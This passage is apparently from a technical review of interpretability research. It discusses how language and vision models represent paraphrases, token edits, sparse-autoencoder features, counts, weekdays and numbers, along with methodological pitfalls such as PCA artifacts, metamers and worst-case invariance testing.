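The choice of token also matters here. At layer 3 of Llama-3-8B, changing the meaning had 24 times the effect of paraphrasing when measured at the last token, and 55 times when averaged over tokens. In Mistral-7B, averaging lowered the ratio from 66 to 11. The absolute effects were much larger with averaging in both models.

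On 200 problems that require combining several facts, Dasgupta and colleagues found that replacing the meaning component at layer 3 had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.06 for the rest. They also used the chosen directions to identify which model a set of activations came from, with 95 per cent accuracy over four model families, compared with 86 per cent for PCA and 89 per cent for contrastive PCA. This suggests that the geometry differs between models, but the result is weak evidence about meaning, because PCA does nearly as well without distinguishing meaning from wording.

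### Ten variants in 4,096 dimensions

For each prompt, the method estimates S_sp from ten paraphrases, but most of the models have 4,096 activations per token. Ten changes can cover at most ten dimensions, so S_sp is zero in at least 4,086 dimensions, and the ratio has no finite value there. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore use ridge regularisation, which adds a small constant ε, for example 0.0001, to the squared change in every direction. They solve S_sc v = λ(S_sp + εI)v, where I is the identity matrix.

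The constant ε can determine which direction has the largest λ. If changes of meaning moved a third unit in the example up or down by 0.1, independently of the other two, and neither paraphrase happened to move it, its squared changes would be 0.01 for meaning and 0 for paraphrase. With ε = 0.0001, its λ would be 0.01/0.0001 = 100, far above unit 1's value of 9. With ε = 0.01, its λ would be 1, the lowest of the three. A large λ may therefore mean only that none of the ten paraphrases happened to move the activations in that direction.

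With this many dimensions, the method would give large values of λ even if meaning and wording had identical effects. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about 0.24 per cent of its squared length in the space spanned by ten others. If all the changes have length 1 and point in random directions, nearly all of each meaning change lies where S_sp is zero, and the ten largest values of λ are about 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If ε is the same at every layer, λ also grows as the activations get larger, which may explain part of its increase with depth.

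Ten meaning-changing variants give at most ten directions with λ above zero, so at least 22 of the 32 directions have λ = 0 and are essentially arbitrary. This would explain why the interventions gave nearly the same results with 10 directions as with 32.

It also makes one comparison with PCA hard to understand. Rearranging the equation gives εv = S_sc v/λ − S_sp v, so every direction with λ above zero is a weighted sum of the twenty recorded changes. PCA on the same 21 sentences needs only 20 directions to cover all such sums. With 32 directions, PCA should leave no more of the distance between two groups outside its span than the informative contrastive directions do. Yet Dasgupta and colleagues report that PCA leaves roughly 30 to 70 per cent outside, against about 1 per cent or less for their method. The 22 arbitrary directions are unlikely to explain the gap, since they would typically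 capture only about half a per cent of a vector's squared length. The two methods probably differed in some other way, such as the sentences used to fit them.

The interventions are better evidence because they use new variants. If the directions reflected only which ten paraphrases were in the first half, new paraphrases would move the activations along them about as much as new meanings do. The new paraphrases have a much smaller effect, so at least some of the directions follow meaning.

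Three checks would show how many. The first is to vary ε over several orders of magnitude and see whether the same directions still rank highest. The second is to run the method on two sets of ten paraphrases, treating one set as if it changed the meaning, to see how large λ gets by chance. The third is to pool the paraphrases of all 1,400 prompts, which would give 14,000 changes, enough in principle to estimate S_sp in every dimension. But this would test for directions shared by all prompts, which is a stronger claim than Dasgupta and colleagues make.

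### Code that differs only in its tokens

Rewording a sentence can change its meaning, but a programming language's rules determine which edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) defines 24 such edits for Java and Python. Six change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and eighteen insert a space that the language ignores. Adding a space after the dot in `.factorial`, for example, changes the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial".

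They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations at the last token of each edited stretch before and after the edit. Cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input layer, rose to a stable high level in the middle layers for most edits, and fell again at the last layer. It starts low because different tokens enter the network as different vectors. The rise shows that the network comes to represent the two versions in largely the same way, and the fall probably occurs because the model is preparing to predict the next token.

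Li and colleagues use raw cosine similarity, so part of the rise could come from a component shared by all the vectors. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because similarity stayed low in the middle layers when the edit put a space inside an empty pair of brackets or between a closing bracket and a dot. Comparing unrelated tokens at each layer would show how much of the rise is due to the edit leaving the meaning intact.

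Both exceptions are rare in real code. On GitHub, the spaced forms were only about 0.06 to 0.14 per cent as common as the usual ones, the lowest shares among the edits the researchers counted. These forms may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to treat them as equivalent to the usual ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats the two versions as different in meaning. Another possibility is that the compared tokens have different functions, since an empty pair of brackets can be a single token before the edit, while the last token after it is only the closing bracket.

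High similarity in the middle layers doesn't guarantee the same answer after an edit. In tests of bug fixing, summarising and translating code, the edits changed whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answer was correct in 6.09 per cent of cases, and in up to 60 per cent for a single edit. Over nine models, the average was 9.26 per cent for changes of naming style and 8.29 per cent for spacing. For the large Qwen model, naming edits changed correctness more often when they also changed how the tokeniser split a name (10.57 per cent, against 6.58 per cent otherwise).

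### Autoencoder features under rewording

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's feature after the texts that activate it most, but those texts don't show how often the feature fails to activate on similar ones. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The test is broader than paraphrase because the new texts only share a theme with the originals, such as watermelons.

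They applied it to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

A feature might fail to activate on a new text because the text is a poor match for the feature's examples. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed people an unlabelled mix of texts that had failed to activate a feature, genuine activating texts, and texts written for other features. The raters judged 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine ones. The researchers also checked whether the new texts copied the examples. A new text shared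 a run of five or more tokens with an example in 3.1 per cent of comparisons, slightly less often than two genuine examples did (3.7 per cent).

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested true paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They used autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. For example, if k = 3 and the scores are 5.0, 4.0, 2.01 and 2.00, the third feature is active and the fourth is not. A rewording that shifts the scores by 0.02 can swap them. In GPT-2, features close to the cutoff disappeared under paraphrase 94.1 per cent of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6 per cent of the time. So when a feature disappears, the activations may have changed only slightly. Plotting the score before the cutoff is applied would give a smoother response curve.

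To find out what makes features fragile, they trained autoencoders with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For rarer features, the share that survived a paraphrase fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size made a difference of only about 2 percentage points.

Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with sensitivity falling in larger dictionaries and rising when more features were active at once. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Huang's largest dictionary has only four times as many features as the smallest, while Tian's has about sixteen times as many. Huang's "rare" features are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, which would make them very common in a dictionary of a million. The group of rare features also changes with k, because a larger k adds weakly active features that are easily lost. Huang and colleagues also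 average a sentence's token vectors before applying the autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct single tokens, so the averages may be unlike its training data.

They then added a training penalty that keeps a sentence's active features ranked above their competitors in its paraphrase. On new sentences, the survival rate of rarer features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555. It rose slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model.

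After the change, the share of active features that stayed active in a paraphrase of the same sentence rose from 69.0 to 75.5 per cent. In a control that used paraphrases of a different sentence, the share also rose, from about 45 to about 51 per cent. Most of the gain therefore also appeared in the control, which suggests that the features had mainly become more persistent in general.

Some features should switch off when a text is paraphrased. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points, describes features for capital letters, prefixes and punctuation. A feature for capital letters is working correctly if it switches off when a rewording removes the capitals. The survival rate is therefore a fair test only for features that are supposed to represent meaning.

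Translation can pick out both language-specific features and features shared across languages. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) uses 1,000 translated sentence pairs per language and averages each feature's activation over the tokens. Since translation keeps the meaning roughly constant, the features whose averages differ most between the two languages are likely to represent the language itself. Such features seem to be rare. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 language-specific features among two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

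The training data affect how much the features of different languages overlap. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), other languages' overlap with English rose from about 77 to 84 per cent as English grew from 20 to 90 per cent of the training data. These figures compare whole languages, so they don't measure how many of a particular sentence's features remain after translation.

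## Sweeps of a number or position in text

Some changes to a text have a natural order, unlike rewordings. A number in a sentence can go from 1 to 100, Monday can become Tuesday, and each new word lengthens a line by a known number of characters. Sweeping such a quantity traces a path through activation space, and the main finding is its shape, which may be a line, a circle, a helix or a more complicated curve.

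### Why the path bends

Suppose three units have overlapping tuning curves for the number of characters so far in a line. They respond most at counts of 0, 10 and 20, and each response falls to zero ten characters from its peak.

| Count | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 3 − unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
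| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The path bends because unit 2's activation rises and then falls, whereas on a straight path each activation would change at a constant rate. The distance from the starting point is 1.41 at a count of 10 and also at 20, but on a straight path it would have doubled. Sixteen such units could cover a line of 150 characters without any activation exceeding 1, and the path would turn at each new peak. Smoother tuning curves would round off the corners.

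A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of activations, may not reveal the bend. In the table, 10 + 10 × (unit 3 − unit 1) gives the exact count in every row, so the probe's R² is 1. But the probe's direction accounts for only 54 per cent of the variance of these five points. The rest comes from the rise and fall of unit 2, which has zero weight in the probe.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

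Some documents, such as old emails, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such a document, a language model has to determine whether the next word fits on the line. This is difficult because the model's input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this.

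They removed the line breaks from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. The character count can't change while the words stay the same, so instead of sweeping a single input, they averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with the same count, which gave one vector for each count from 1 to 150.

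Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance of these averages. The path looks like a helix in the first three and has a more complex twist in the next three. The accuracy of a linear probe trained after layer 1 didn't reveal this curve. The probe had an R² of 0.985, which would mean a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes, one per count, which didn't assume a straight line, and these had a typical error of 5 as well.

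A crosscoder found ten features that cover the range with overlapping tuning curves, much like the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Two are active at most character counts. One responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Together, the ten features reproduce the path closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, like the corners in the toy example. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, which is evidence against a larger dictionary simply dividing a curve into narrower ranges.

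*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports hill-shaped tuning curves for position in other, openly available models. It also finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. Automatic labels for the features often missed their role in counting.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The token for each line break carries information about the width of the line it ends. Attention heads compare that width with the count at the current token to detect the end of the current line. The higher the attention score of two tokens (a dot product of their transformed vectors), the more a head attends to the earlier one.

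If the count i and the width k each lay on a straight line, the score would be roughly proportional to i × k. With ten characters left, that product is 40 × 50 = 2,000 on a line of 50 characters and 90 × 100 = 9,000 on a line of 100, so no single threshold could detect the end of a line. If the count and width are angles on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount δ. The score is then cos(k − i − δ), which peaks when k − i = δ, whatever the width. (Here one character corresponds to a fixed small angle.)

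Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar with the more complicated curve, twisting it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One head isn't enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters are left. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the heads' summed outputs trace a curve that gives each number of characters left a distinct position. Two principal components capture 92 per cent of this curve's variance.

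Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a classifier using this boundary scored a true line break higher than another token 91 per cent of the time.

### Changing the count inside the network

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers first deleted the count's main directions from the activations at one early layer. Predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. This control is lenient because random directions usually contain little of the variation in the activations, but its leniency wouldn't explain why the damage was limited to line breaks.

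Gurnee and colleagues then took a text wrapped at 50 characters whose last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. At three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true character count and added the one for another count. They repeated this for a range of counts, which swept the represented count while the text stayed the same. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to alter the prediction.

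The mechanism also suggested a way to make the model err. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prose disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly related to code.

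### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) swept the day or month and the duration in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven days and seven durations gave 49 prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations gave 144. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations at the day or month token formed a circle in the top two principal components at many layers.

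For the causal test, they fitted a linear map from the top five components to positions on a circle, with the days spaced evenly around it. They moved a prompt's activations to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

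However, a circle can exist without being useful for the task. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how such circles can arise from patterns in text. How often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, and they prove that this regularity produces a circle in word embeddings. The circle remains even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months.

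*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers. A set of 28 neurons performs the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, using waves with periods suited to base 10, not to 7 or 12. Six months after August would be 8 + 6 = 14, which the model still has to convert to February. This needn't conflict with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because moving a point on the circle could change which month the network converts into a number.

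### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the numbers 0 to 360 through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The activations after its first layer contained strong waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They combined these patterns into a generalised helix:

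h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here a is the number, C is a fitted matrix, and each period T adds one cosine and one sine. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but different positions on the line and on the circle with period 100.

To test the helix, the researchers gave the model an addition problem with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. The table compares this with other ways of describing the right number's activations, using the best layer for each:

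| What they inserted | a + b | 1.5 × a |
|---|---|---|
| The actual activations | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial, nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The helix works better for addition than the top nine principal components, even though no other nine dimensions capture more variance than those components. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to which shape the network uses. The helix does worse than the components for multiplication by 1.5, so number representations probably contain structure that the helix leaves out.

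A straight line fitted to the activations for 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, but over this range that corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, too large to tell 57 from 58 reliably. When Kantamneni and Tegmark used this line to add numbers, fewer than 20 per cent of the answers were right, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J itself.

They propose that the model adds by combining the two helices, as one adds angles on a clock face. This requires the formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate the step where the network computes it. The evidence was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J.

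### Curves that come from the analysis

The main objection to these shapes is that averaging and projection can produce smooth curves from almost any gradually changing signal. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows this for a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction. It proves that, in a long walk through a high-dimensional space, the k-th principal component follows a cosine wave with k half-cycles, so plotting the first component against the second gives an arc, and adding the third gives a twisting curve.

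For a random walk, the k-th principal component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second. The first six together explain about 91 per cent. This is close to the 95 per cent for character counts, which makes that figure less impressive than it sounds.

A random walk has this property because nearby points share most of their steps, so similarity falls gradually with distance along the path. The same happens with other smooth signals. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Maxwell Shinn showing that smooth or slightly shifted signals produce oscillating components even when the data contain no oscillation.

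Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples in their curve in much the same way. If each count's vector resembles only those of neighbouring counts, projecting all 150 vectors into a few dimensions makes the path ripple. Ordinary waves explained at most 10 per cent less variance than the principal components. The ripples are therefore weak evidence of a special code for counting. The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from the attention heads and the interventions.

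The short waves in the number helix are harder to dismiss as phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that in phantom oscillations each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. Smoothness alone wouldn't favour waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The wave with a period of 100 is more doubtful, because it completes one cycle from 0 to 99, as a gradually changing signal might. Kantamneni and Tegmark were also cautious about slow waves, and included this one partly because people count in base 10.

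Averaging activations over many texts can make them appear to change gradually when they don't, even before any projection. Suppose a network has only two states, "early in the line" and "late in the line", and switches between them at a different count in each text. Every individual activation is then at one of two points, but the average moves smoothly from one to the other as the count increases. The averages for neighbouring counts also come largely from the same lines, and so from text with the same topics and words. With too little text, this overlap alone could make the averages change gradually.

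Several controls help, though each answers a different part of the objection:

- **Shuffled labels.** If the experimenter assigns the counts or numbers at random, the fitted curve should stop working. This shows that the order matters, but a random walk would pass too, because shuffling destroys its smoothness as well. To test the shape itself, one needs artificial data that change just as gradually.
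- **Held-out contexts.** The experimenter fits the curve on some texts and checks that averages from other texts fall in the same places. Drift caused by particular topics shouldn't reappear. Plotting individual activations as well would reveal the two-state network.
- **Interventions along the path.** Moving the activations along the curve should change the output in the matching order, and moving them equally far in other directions should not.

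Kantamneni and Tegmark used versions of all three. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect on the answers. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat principal components on the other 20 per cent. They also fitted the slow circle without any number ending in 3, and the missing numbers fell roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95.

The seven weekday points can be joined into a closed loop in 360 orders, counting both directions as the same, so random points would have a 1 in 360 chance of giving the calendar order. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation for the calendar circles, but the order of the points doesn't show that the space between them means anything.

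### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the space has a meaning. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" before a weekday moved its activations towards the previous day, and "very late" moved them towards the next.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They then intervened by moving the activations along each curve in small steps. Moving from Monday to Thursday along the curve shifted the model's answers through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved along a straight line between the same two points instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

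They also fitted curves to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along them with distances along the activation curves. The correlation was 0.999 for ages and 0.89 for months. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, it was 0.36 for ages and 0.53 for months.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes the continuous interpretation for weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where changing the activations changes the answer fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 of the same model, the output changed in steps, hardly moving near each weekday and changing quickly in between. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the seven days, like spokes.

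They also looked for inputs whose activations might fall in the gaps between days. Clock times, as in "It was {time} on {day}", moved the activations around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance along a direction that separates late from early, outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

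Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. The activations moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed near one day's spoke.

In ordinary web text, points for the same weekday were widely scattered, mostly because differences in context shifted the points for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shift by replacing the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clusters rather than a filled ring.

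This is strong evidence against reading the weekday ring as a continuous clock, at least in the early layers, but weaker evidence about other curves, because people rarely need a value between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues note this, and add that the weekday names among the possible outputs contribute to the steps but don't fully explain them. Colours and temperatures have values in between, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that a model's descriptions of both changed smoothly when the researchers moved activations between average points. Repeating that test at early layers would show whether the steps are specific to weekdays.

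Leaving values out of the fit is another way to test the space between known points. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) fitted a sphere to the activations for objects in the night sky, in models with around 100 billion parameters, and predicted the positions of objects left out of the fit. The results were significant for all but one of the models, with R² values as high as 65 to 85 per cent and median errors as low as 12° to 21°, compared with 90° for random guesses.

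## From a curve to a claim about a concept

Suppose a unit responds strongly to photographs of dogs and weakly to other photographs, and its activation hardly changes as a dog photograph rotates. An experimenter might argue as follows:

1. The unit's response curve is flat under rotation.
2. The unit is selective for dogs.
3. Therefore, the network represents dogs independently of their orientation.

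The same argument can be made for any transformation T and any content C. It isn't valid as it stands, even if a baseline of unrelated photographs has ruled out insensitivity. The conclusion depends on five further premises, any of which can be false while both observations are true.

### Premise 1: the swept inputs stand for all relevant inputs

A sweep follows one path through an enormous space of possible images. The unit might respond to dogs at every angle but also respond to pictures without dogs, which a sweep that only rotates dogs would not reveal.

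Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, synthesised inputs to look for such cases. Their method has four steps:

1. Record a network's activations at one stage for a natural image or sound.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations at that stage. The network's weights stay fixed.
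3. Keep the result only if its activations match the original's far better than two random natural examples match each other, and the network puts it in the same class as the original.
4. Ask people what it is.

They call the result a model metamer, after the metamers of colour vision, which are physically different lights that look identical. Once one stage matches, all later stages match too, because they receive the same activations.

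They tested ten image networks, asking people to choose among 16 categories, and two speech networks, asking people to pick out one of 793 words. About 20 people took part in each experiment. People recognized the metamers less well with each successive stage, and for the image networks they performed close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks classified the metamers as well as they classified the natural images.

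The method matches every unit at the chosen stage, so a noise-like picture can produce nearly the same activation in the dog unit as a photograph of a dog. The unit's curve for rotated dogs would still be flat.

Neither more training data nor training without labels solved the problem. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, made metamers more recognisable, but those from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images. How well people recognised a network's metamers was closely related to how well other networks did, which suggests that much of the mismatch comes from quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that metamers optimised for several networks at once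 can look natural.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe a related failure, in which the content of the image changes but the network's output doesn't. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards, so that its final activations determine the image exactly. A thousand of these activations are the class scores, and the rest aren't used for classification. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused activations from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first.

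A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so a network that reduces it to 1,000 scores has to lose information, and some different images will share the same scores. Surprisingly, the lost information includes what the picture shows. Gradient descent also found similar images for ResNet-152, with approximately matching scores, so the effect isn't limited to reversible networks.

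Excessive invariance can also cause errors on images that nobody optimised. In one experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues added a clue to each training picture of a handwritten digit, either a single pixel whose position identified the digit or a background texture that did. In the test pictures, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. A ResNet made no errors on the training pictures, but its test error rate was 74 per cent without the pixel and 88 per cent with random textures, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. The network had largely learned to ignore the digits. Distorting the digits while leaving the clue in place would probably have produced a very flat curve for the network's output.

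Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, produced flat curves of this kind for photographs. Their algorithm gradually changes one photograph, say of a goose, towards another, say of a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the change that would alter the network's confidence in "goose", then adds a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looks like the terrier. The team then blended the goose into this image in a straight line and measured the confidence along the way. Over about 1,000 photographs with five targets each, average confidence in the original class was 0.96 for ResNet-50 and 0.94 for DeiT-S, a vision transformer.

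For ResNet-50, the final image differs from the real terrier photograph by an average of less than 1 per cent of the brightness range, so it is close to an ordinary adversarial example. But the path to it is unusual, because with standard adversarial examples confidence fell almost to zero between the two ends.

The problem persists in recent tests of image classifiers. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) heavily distorted small photographs while keeping a classifier's answer correct. At the largest distortion, the classifier was right every time, with almost complete confidence, while a second network recognised only 48.5 per cent of the images. A pilot with five people gave a similar result, but it is too small to measure the gap between people and networks. All of these experiments use networks much smaller than current multimodal models, so they don't establish how large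 the problem is in those models.

If a claim about the dog unit covers only photographs, it is fair to discount synthesised images because they hardly ever occur in practice, but the experimenter should state that limit. This reasoning doesn't apply to the digit experiment, where the test images were ordinary digits and the network had learned the wrong thing.

The best test is to search for the changes a unit tolerates instead of choosing them in advance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for images as different as possible from a reference image while holding one unit's activation steady. For 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it found images further from the reference than those produced by any rotation, shift or change of scale tested, and they reduced activation much less than the most extreme of those transformations did. Maximising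 the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising the difference in deep layers produced changes such as a new viewpoint. An experimenter could use the results to decide which transformations to sweep next.

### Premise 2: the average stands for each case

Suppose the unit's activation for each of four dog photographs is 1 at three angles and 0 at a fourth, and the angle that gives 0 is different for each photograph. The average activation is then 0.75 at every angle, so the plotted curve is flat even though each photograph has an angle at which the unit doesn't respond.

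In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found something similar in ResNet-50's classifications. They rotated photographs by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 24 pixels, using a grid of 775 combinations. An image counted as correct in the worst case only if the network classified it correctly at every point on the grid.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random transformation | Worst case |
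|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| On the worst of ten random transformations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

For about two thirds of the images, the network in the middle row gave a wrong answer under at least one combination of rotation and shift, even though its accuracy was slightly higher on randomly transformed images than on unaltered ones. Average accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the network is invariant to small rotations and shifts.

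The changes can be much smaller than this. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted or resized photographs by a single pixel, which people can't notice. When they shrank photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, the top answer changed for 29 per cent of photographs in one version of ResNet-50 and 20 per cent in another. When they moved the cropping window instead, the rates were 14 and 6 per cent. These are rates for ordinary one-pixel changes, not ones chosen to cause errors. Azulay and Weiss attribute the failures to aliasing, and add that data augmentation teaches invariance only for images similar to those in the training set.

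A sweep is good for finding bad cases because it can try every value of one or two parameters. Gradient methods, the usual tool for finding adversarial examples, do badly here. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search reduced the standard network's accuracy to 31.4 per cent, but their gradient search got stuck on small local peaks and reduced it only to 63.1 per cent. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports the same problem with simulated camera roll on an aircraft, where a gradient attack did no better than random search, while a method that searches the whole range found worse cases. Averaging a sweep therefore discards information that is hard to get in other ways.

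However, the worst case gets worse as more points are tested. If a network had an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each of 775 grid points, it would fail somewhere on 99.96 per cent of images. Worst-case figures from sweeps with different numbers of steps are therefore not comparable. Reporting how much of the range fails for each image also helps. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed at only a few grid points, but a significant minority failed at 20 per cent or more of them.

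Current models are more stable, but the problem hasn't gone away. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made slight changes to the exposure of images in a set of science questions and recorded how often the final answer changed:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
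| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 initially got 8.2 per cent of the questions wrong. If both percentages refer to the same questions, at least 13.5 per cent went from a right answer to a wrong one, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. Some models also vary their reasoning when given the same image twice, so the experimenter should subtract the rate of change over repeated runs.

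Accuracy can even stay level while many answers change. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) shifted images given to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. The shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The answer changed in 6.2 per cent of trials, but at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8 per cent of images.

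Other recent tests found effects of roughly the same size. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that 4 to 9 per cent of small changes altered a model's answer, depending on the model, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also sensitive to shifts. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), most mild distortions had little effect, but the worst ones lowered accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points. The problem also occurs in models that don't answer questions. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which moving an image by one pixel changed its nearest neighbour in the representations of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP.

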